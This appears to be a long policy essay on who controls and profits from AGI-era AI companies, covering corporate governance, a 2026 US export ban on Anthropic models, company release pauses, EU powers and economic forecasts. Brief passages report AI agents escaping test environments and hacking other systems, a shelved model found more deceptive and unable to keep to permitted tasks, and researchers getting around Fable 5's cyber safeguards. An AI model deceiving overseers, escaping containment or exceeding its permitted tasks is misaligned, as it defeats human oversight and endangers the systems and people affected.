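Advice to save for AGI often relies on the long-run record of shares, especially American ones. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, a 1999 paper by Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann, tests how typical that record is using share prices from 39 countries, including some whose markets had closed or broken down. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation, the most of any country. The median for the others was 0.8 per cent. Excluding dividends, $1,000 would have grown over 75 years to about $23,500 at the American rate and $1,800 at the median rate.

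Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty reached a similar conclusion in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, a 2022 study of 39 developed countries from 1841 to 2019. They deliberately included markets that later did badly. They estimated that someone who held a broad range of one country's shares for 30 years had a 12 per cent chance of losing money after inflation.

When a country's market is wiped out, savers who hold only that market lose far more than those who spread their money across many. Suppose an investor puts equal sums into 20 countries' markets. Over 50 years, 18 of them return 5 per cent a year and two close with nothing left. Historians who study only the surviving markets would report a return of 5 per cent a year, slightly more than the 4.8 per cent the investor earns. But anyone who kept all their savings in one of the two closed markets would lose everything,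 and the data from surviving markets would omit that loss.

Investing across many countries has protected savers well against seizure, because governments rarely all seize property at once. It would protect them much less if most of the world's profits came from a few AGI companies under one government.

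## Company documents: who decides at the leading AI developers

The companies most likely to build AGI have already written rules about who gets their profits and who makes their decisions. Most of these rules are public, in charters, share offerings and agreements with regulators. They show who would legally control AGI if one of these companies built it soon, and how much of the profit a saver could claim.

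OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A translator who loses her job to an AI system can't sue, even though the directors are supposed to consider her interests.

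### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It needed billions of dollars for computers, so in 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. It limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). It expected to set lower limits for later investors. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

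The 2019 rules also limited investors' influence over decisions. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on payouts to investors. The paperwork investors signed began with a prominent statement that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. OpenAI was willing to merge with another developer to avoid a dangerous race, even if that left investors with nothing.

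In the for-profit company's operating agreement with investors, OpenAI advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it would be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It also kept the right to reinvest all its cash and accepted no obligation ever to make a profit. OpenAI could therefore set *d*, the fraction of profit paid out in the income formula, to zero without breaking any promise.

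The warning is weak evidence that money will stop mattering, because companies routinely warn investors about remote risks, and investors who read this one still put in billions. The right to pay nothing is more informative, because OpenAI could use it even if money still mattered a great deal.

OpenAI said in 2019 that it might change its capped-return arrangement as the world changed, and it reportedly agreed later to let the caps rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times after ten years.

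### What the nonprofit received instead

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors held the rest. The foundation also got a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

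Suppose the old caps limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total, and that they were paid first. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but a 26 per cent stake would bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps and would now receive $2.6 trillion, plus the value of the warrant. Leaving the warrant aside, the caps were better for the nonprofit only if total payouts exceeded about $1.35 trillion. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the nonprofit gave up money in the most profitable futures in exchange for a secure share in less profitable ones.

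OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had explained the change in a letter to staff in May 2025, writing that the cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". The cap matters only if one company becomes enormously profitable, which is the case OpenAI introduced it for. If competition keeps profits as low as Goldstein and Salib expect, no investor would reach the cap, so keeping or removing it would make no financial difference to investors or the public. A better argument for removing it is that ordinary shares are easier to value and sell, which helps a company that needs to raise a lot of money.

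In *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop an earlier version of OpenAI's restructuring, under which the nonprofit would have lost control of the company. They argued that a charity set up to make AGI benefit humanity could not sell its control over AGI, because no sum of money would serve that purpose as well. They also counted the profit cap among the safeguards the public would lose. The following month OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, which gave the critics most of what they wanted on control rights. It still dropped the cap, so they got much less of what they wanted on cash-flow rights.

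Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had also sued, claiming the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The attorneys general are now the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI to its promises.

### The nonprofit's remaining powers

In an October 2025 memorandum, the California Attorney General (2025) conditionally agreed not to object to the restructuring. The nonprofit appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's approval to change the mission, sell major assets or, in most cases, create new shares that can vote for directors.

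On questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model even if its risks fall within OpenAI's thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a board member.

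The nonprofit also gets free use of the company's AI models, research and staff, as far as it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two boards disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's decision stands. Shareholders have no such right, however many shares they own. This right is relevant to the use version of the claim because the nonprofit could have AGI work on a disease whose sufferers can't pay, without outbidding anyone for the computers.

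OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general has no explicit veto under the memorandum but could use the notice period to go to court. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without his office's written consent.

These powers are strong on paper, but they belong to a small board that the public doesn't elect. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current directors, and that nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The memorandum required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the foundation's board. Most of the foundation's directors could still be running the company they are supposed to supervise.

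A stock-market listing would test OpenAI's structure. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* treated OpenAI as likely to go public alongside Anthropic. Fried said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should investors dislike its structure.

### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It had described its rules in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public, and then in a series of amendments. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company calls its structure "novel". It has five classes of shares:

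- **Class A** shares are the ones the public can buy. They have a claim on profit and one vote each.
- **Class N** shares have the same claim on profit but no votes, except where the law requires them. Amazon and Google hold most of their stakes in this form.
- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven founders. It has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profit.
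- **Class T** is also a single share. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and gives the trust the power to elect a majority of the board.
- **Class E** shares go to employees other than the founders. They have votes on a few matters and no claim on profit.

The trust has the right to fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats. The founders' share decides elections for the other three and any other question put to shareholders generally, because it always carries 50.1 per cent of those votes, no matter how many new shares the company sells.

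The founders' votes are therefore separate from their wealth. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own roughly 9 per cent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. If they do, they will own about 2 per cent of Anthropic between them but still hold the majority of general votes. These donations could spread the income from AGI without spreading control over it.

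Public shareholders can vote, but Anthropic tells them in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". Lichtenberg describes two exceptions. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders could decide the outcome. The founders also lose their share of the vote once the number of them still at the company has been below three for 90 days, which might take decades.

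Anthropic expects to pay no dividends "in the foreseeable future" (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*), so for now its shareholders can profit only by selling their shares.

Giving up votes hasn't usually cost investors money. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others for the same claim on profit. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The structure may not have caused the higher returns, because founders of the most promising companies can probably demand more votes. But the figures suggest that savers can do well from investing in a company without having a say in it.

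### How much the trust can do

The trust's power comes from choosing directors. Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they can't order Anthropic to hold back a model. They would have to elect or remove directors to get a board that would do it.

The trust can lose its board majority if one of its seats is empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four seats was vacant in October 2026, before the listing. The trust had chosen three of the six serving directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's three choices had voted against the other three directors, Amodei's side would have won.

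The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors. The trust has five seats, with one-year terms that can be renewed without limit (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank. Their independence from shareholders protects them from pressure to put profit first, but no public body can replace them if they make bad decisions.

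Other people can overrule the trust in some circumstances. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish it and remove the directors it had chosen. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter see this as a strength, because trustees who know that investors could remove them won't go too far. A critic of the trust worries in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that such provisions might leave it with little real power. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that since the restructuring, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he's right, the power to overrule the trust has moved from investors to the people who work at the company.

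Anthropic's large suppliers also have influence through their contracts. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, but neither has a general vote. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Zinner points out that its suppliers' contracts govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment, but adds that this doesn't show any supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. The rights would matter most if Anthropic ran short of money, when even a supplier with no general vote might be able to set conditions for continuing to provide computing power.

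### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

The other large American developers have simpler rules, and in each of them one or two founders control most of the votes.

SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Musk holds SpaceX shares that carry extra votes. A regulatory filing made before SpaceX took over xAI listed him with about 42 per cent of the shares and 79 per cent of the votes.

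Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has three classes of shares, carrying ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own little more than a tenth of the company but have just over half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15 per cent of Meta but has about 60 per cent of its votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

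A founder with most of the votes can replace directors who oppose him. He can also block any change to the charter and pass any change that the board proposes, unless the law or the charter gives another class of shareholders a separate vote. Neither Alphabet nor Meta has an outside body that chooses most of its directors, as Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit do.

| Company | Who has the economic stake | Who has the votes | Who appoints the board | Who can change the rules |
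|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (October 2025) | Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47% | The foundation, in elections for directors | The foundation | The foundation must approve major changes and notify California's attorney general of some |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, founders about 9%, others the rest | Founders' share 50.1%, all Class A shares 49.9% | The trust fills four seats and the founders' share decides three | The founders on general matters, and with employees they may be able to overrule the trust |
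| SpaceX (before the xAI merger) | Musk about 42% | Musk about 79% | Musk | Musk, with the board |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin little more than 10% | Page and Brin just over 50% | Page and Brin, if they agree | Page and Brin, with the board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg under 15% | Zuckerberg about 60% | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with the board |

Alphabet and Meta began paying dividends in 2024. That year, Alphabet distributed about $7 billion of its $100 billion profit, and Meta about $5 billion of its $62 billion. Both spent far more on buying back their own shares, which also returns money to shareholders. So the founders who firmly control these companies have shared profits with shareholders who can't outvote them. But both companies compete for investors and for staff whom they pay partly in shares, which gives them reasons to keep shareholders happy. A controller of AGI might not have those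 reasons.

### An index-fund saver's share

Most people who own part of these companies do so through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list. Suppose a saver has $100,000 in a fund that keeps 2 per cent of its money in Anthropic. At the offer price of $83, her $2,000 pays for about 24 shares. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, which at that price means about 18 billion shares, so she owns a little over one billionth of the company.

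If Anthropic one day earned $100 billion after tax in a year and paid out half, she would receive $67 in dividends. She would need $7,500 of its shares to own five billionths of the company, the stake in the earlier income example.

If two thirds of Anthropic's shares are Class A, her 24 shares carry about one billionth of the general vote. The fund's manager normally casts those votes, however, and the founders' single share outweighs all the Class A shares together. Class A shares have no vote on the trust's four board seats.

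If she doubled her savings, she would get $134 instead of $67 but no more influence. Even an investor who bought every Class A share that the founders don't own, and so owned more than half of the company, would lose every general vote on which the founders agreed.

### When formal power failed

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It had the legal right to do so. Altman had no direct stake in the company and only one seat on the board, and OpenAI had told investors for years that the nonprofit was in charge.

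Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computers and could hire its staff. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*.

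Accounts of the directors' motives differ. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, while Gioino reports that safety concerns were part of the reason. The board had the formal power to run OpenAI, but the employees and Microsoft had the effective power to make its decision worthless, because the board would have controlled little if the staff had left.

Fried and Reiter compare the episode with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 this board refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever shares, and the next year Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand there. Unilever later spun off its whole ice-cream business. Fried and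 Reiter argue that in both cases the people appointed to guard a mission ended up damaging it.

There are too few cases to treat this as a rule, but it is a warning. The Ben & Jerry's board lasted two decades before its public defeat, and OpenAI's directors might have done better if they had explained themselves to staff first. Anthropic's trust hasn't yet faced a comparable dispute. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the people with authority to pause a release would still do so after the company missed a revenue target.

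The 2023 crisis may be a poor guide to events after AGI, because the employees won by threatening to withhold work that OpenAI couldn't replace. If AI systems could have done that work, the directors could have let everyone leave. Formal control might therefore matter more after AGI than it did in 2023. That would strengthen the use version of the claim and make the rules on who appoints directors more important than they seem now.

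Formal control might also matter less if a dismissed chief executive refused to leave and the AI still followed their orders, as *On Owning Galaxies* warned. Charters and share offerings don't cover who holds the passwords or who can change a model's instructions, and companies have good security reasons to keep these permissions secret. Governments can also order a company to withhold a model, regardless of its charter.

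## Events of 2026: who decided whether models were released

On 12 June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from offering its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Neither the company's directors nor its investors could prevent this. The models shared one underlying system. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

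A letter from the Commerce Department reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

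### A voluntary scheme and a compulsory order

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule this out. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told officials to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities, and stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under the scheme, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, pointed out that developers would have little ability to challenge that decision.

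The Commerce Department relied on export law instead. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. It had regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because the letter applied to foreigners everywhere.

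It is doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable users see only the model's answers, not its code or trained parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The department might reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own systems on its answers. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, although the ban covered Canadians and Germans too.

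The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he found its authority at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled information. He was less sure that this could justify banning all foreign access. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

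### What the two sides said about the danger

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Amazon had invested some $8 billion in Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) cited media reports that Amazon took the findings to the White House. Amazon was a large shareholder but had no general vote in Anthropic, so it may have done more to get Fable 5 withdrawn this way than it could have done as a shareholder.

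David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. He compared the model's output to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details of the danger and that the flaws were minor. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders could check it because most of the tested models were on sale. If the result is right, the ban did very little to keep attackers from getting such code.

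The government's motives are also in dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then celebrated the export ban as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. A federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures in March, within weeks of Anthropic's lawsuit. In August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. In a separate case, a divided appeals court later sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The export ban lasted less than three weeks, far less than the five months between the judge's temporary block and her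 fuller ruling.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mostly stayed out of the talks. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that a co-founder, Tom Brown, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". An annex to his letter listed them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

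Six days after the ban began, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence he had used and whether rival models had the same abilities. They also had to ask who in the administration would decide when to restore access.

Anthropic made several concessions. It built a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised officials early access to important new models, and offered staff and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier work, so not all of it was offered in exchange for lifting the ban. The bargain still resembles the one in Grossman and Hart's printer example, because the government could stop Anthropic from selling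 its best product, and Anthropic offered it computing power and early access.

Lutnick kept the right to bring the ban back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and did not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### What the ban cost customers and investors

Customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products, so most probably lost quality and time rather than the ability to work. One customer, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the US on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model "integral to building and operating its platform". Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the ban, so few customers could have come to depend on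 it. A ban on a model that hospitals or payroll systems had relied on for years would do far more damage.

Legion had few grounds for challenging the order because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. A customer therefore has to argue, as Legion did, that officials acted entirely outside their legal authority. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued.

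The best figures on how the ban affected investors are forecasts rather than measured losses. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion to about $720 billion once the ban ended. Its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Anthropic listed in November at $1.5 trillion. Its shareholders made money even though a cabinet secretary could take the company's main product off the market, so the ban doesn't seem to have done them lasting harm.

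Foreign customers had more reason to worry about the future. Lawfare describes a loss of trust that will be hard to repair. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its new model as having top abilities "without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers abroad to use open-weight models.

### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners the government had approved. OpenAI had planned to open them to everyone, and Sam Altman said publicly that the government had requested the limit, which he called "bad news". The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July.

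No law required OpenAI to wait for this clearance. Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing because companies need permission in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the ban on Anthropic's models was an implicit threat to every other developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the executive order.

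The GPT-5.6 case weakens the suspicion that officials only wanted to hurt Anthropic. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats it as showing that Anthropic was not a special case. But OpenAI may have had its own reasons to keep officials happy, and two cases in two weeks are weak evidence for a general rule. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the government's scheme as voluntary and warned that it would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

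Officials finished the scheme in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), a Lawfare article from October, found that outsiders still didn't know which models the scheme covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether developers could share a covered model with foreign governments. Conner's Center for American Progress article points out that, under secret rules, officials could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and keep it from the Democrats. This is close to the choice the committee faces in *AI 2027*. The example is hypothetical, and there is no sign that officials have done anything like it, but if they did, the public might not find out until after the vote.

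The government also has much less power over open-weight and Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials left open-weight models out of the scheme. The scheme relies on developers' cooperation, which Chinese companies are unlikely to offer. A customer who lost access to the best American model could download a Chinese one that was a few months behind.

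### Companies that held back their own models

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

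Amodei announced a broader pause on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would stop general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making AI more capable.

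These decisions probably made the public safer, and both companies gave up sales to make them. But the public had no part in them. A customer can't sue a company for declining to launch a product, and a small shareholder who disagreed could do little except sell their shares.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has a published procedure for such decisions. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to test general-purpose models and to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because AI agents at both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.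 Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers those tests.

The European Commission can remove a model from the European market, but it can't make a company or a foreign government supply one. In June, Europeans lost access to Fable 5 because of a letter from the US government, and no European institution could restore it.

| Decision | Who decided | Who else was involved | Who could appeal | What users and shareholders could do |
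|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US Commerce Department | Amazon's researchers, and Anthropic in the talks that followed | The letter lifting the ban offered no appeal against a new one, but companies could sue | Users could sue or switch models, and investors could lobby |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Officials approved the first partners | There was no formal order to appeal against | Wait, or use another model |
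| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | No outsider had to agree | Nobody outside the company | Wait, or use another model |
| Pause on new releases, November | Anthropic | No outsider had to agree | Nobody outside the company | Users could wait, and shareholders could sell |
| Power to restrict models in the EU, since August | European Commission | The developer, which has a right to be heard | The developer, in the EU's courts | Businesses that build on a model can file complaints |

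### Product safety or control over access?

These decisions can look like ordinary regulation and product judgement. Governments recall cars and medicines, and companies delay products that fail their tests. Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The ban was short, users had good substitutes, and members of both parties demanded an explanation.

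A few officials also decide on car recalls, but they normally have to show that the car is defective or breaks a published standard, and the manufacturer can contest their finding. In June the government named no standard that Fable 5 had failed. It then chose privately who could have Mythos 5 first. Legion had a contract and was willing to pay, but for 18 days nobody could buy access to Fable 5 at any price. The use version of the claim was true of Fable 5 for those 18 days, whether or not the officials were right about the danger.

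Losing access to these systems did little economic harm because none had yet replaced most human labour. People who lost access kept their wages and did the work another way. After AGI, a shutdown could stop much of the economy. That would make the power to order one far more valuable, but using it would also have greater drawbacks. Even in June the government had reason to end the ban quickly because, as Rozenshtein observed, a long one might have shaken confidence in American AI.

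Each decision-maker could also block a release but not secure one alone, because a model reached the public only if its developer and the government both allowed it. This makes it harder for any of them to favour its own customers. But the people in control can still use a model that is withheld from the public. Under Anthropic's November rules, its researchers can start using a new model after two weeks, while the public waits for better filters. Three days after signing the June order, Trump signed a memorandum that told national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

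## Surveys: what economists expect and what the public wants

The public had no vote on any of these decisions. In the same year, pollsters asked Americans who should make such decisions and who should get AI companies' profits, and economists forecast in a much longer survey how much AI would change incomes.

### How the expert survey worked

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

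Only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those who didn't, so the researchers gave extra weight to the underrepresented groups. Weighting can't correct for the bias that would result if people who take AI seriously were more willing to spend a day on the questions.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The rapid scenario is close to AGI with capable robots,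 but it is not full automation because people still do some tasks better.

### Forecasts and conditional forecasts

An ordinary forecast is what someone expects after considering everything that might happen, while a conditional forecast is what they would expect if one particular thing happened, however unlikely they think it is. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the slow one 39 per cent.

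Their forecasts for labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, illustrate the difference. For 2050 the median economist expected 55 per cent in the rapid scenario, 57 in the moderate and 59.2 in the slow. Weighting these by the chances above gives 57.6 per cent, close to the 58.3 per cent they forecast overall (the two needn't match exactly because these are medians). If they had expected 45 per cent in the rapid scenario, the weighted figure would have been only 1.4 points lower. Economists can therefore give an unremarkable overall forecast even if they expect a very bad outcome in a scenario they consider unlikely.

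| | Recent figure | Economists, 2050 | Economists, 2050, if progress is rapid | AI specialists, 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

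Labour force participation would fall even with slow AI progress, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-percentage-point gap between the slow and rapid scenarios to AI. That gap is about 11 million people at today's population, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

Workers as a group would still gain. By the economists' figures, the American economy would produce $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid progress, compared with $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. Workers would receive 45 per cent of the larger amount, or $24.6 trillion, compared with half of the smaller one, or $21.9 trillion, so total pay would be about an eighth higher. People who had left the workforce would get none of that pay and would depend on savings, relatives or the state.

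These forecasts are far from those of the growth models, in which labour's share falls towards zero. Economists cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population as reasons for caution. Their forecasts may also have been too close to historical figures because the survey displayed those figures prominently beside the questions.

The economists were also much less certain than their medians suggest. Their combined individual estimates give roughly a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45 per cent in 2050 if progress were rapid. They disagreed mostly about the economic outcomes within a given scenario, which accounted for about 40 per cent of the spread in participation forecasts for 2050. Disagreement about which scenario was coming accounted for 0.2 per cent. Some of the 40 per cent may come from economists imagining different robots when they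 read the same description, but Karger and colleagues think this effect was small.

The investment writer Larry Swedroe concludes in Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* that people should own assets rather than rely only on wages. This advice is sensible if the economists are right, and it counts against the savings version of the claim for the next few decades. But it depends on companies and courts continuing to treat shareholders as they do now.

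The forecasts are much less informative about control. The richest tenth is about 13 million American households, and nearly all of them have as little say in what AI companies do as the teacher with 1,000 non-voting shares. This group's share of wealth could reach 80 per cent whether seven founders or an elected body made the decisions.

### What the economists' statement asks for

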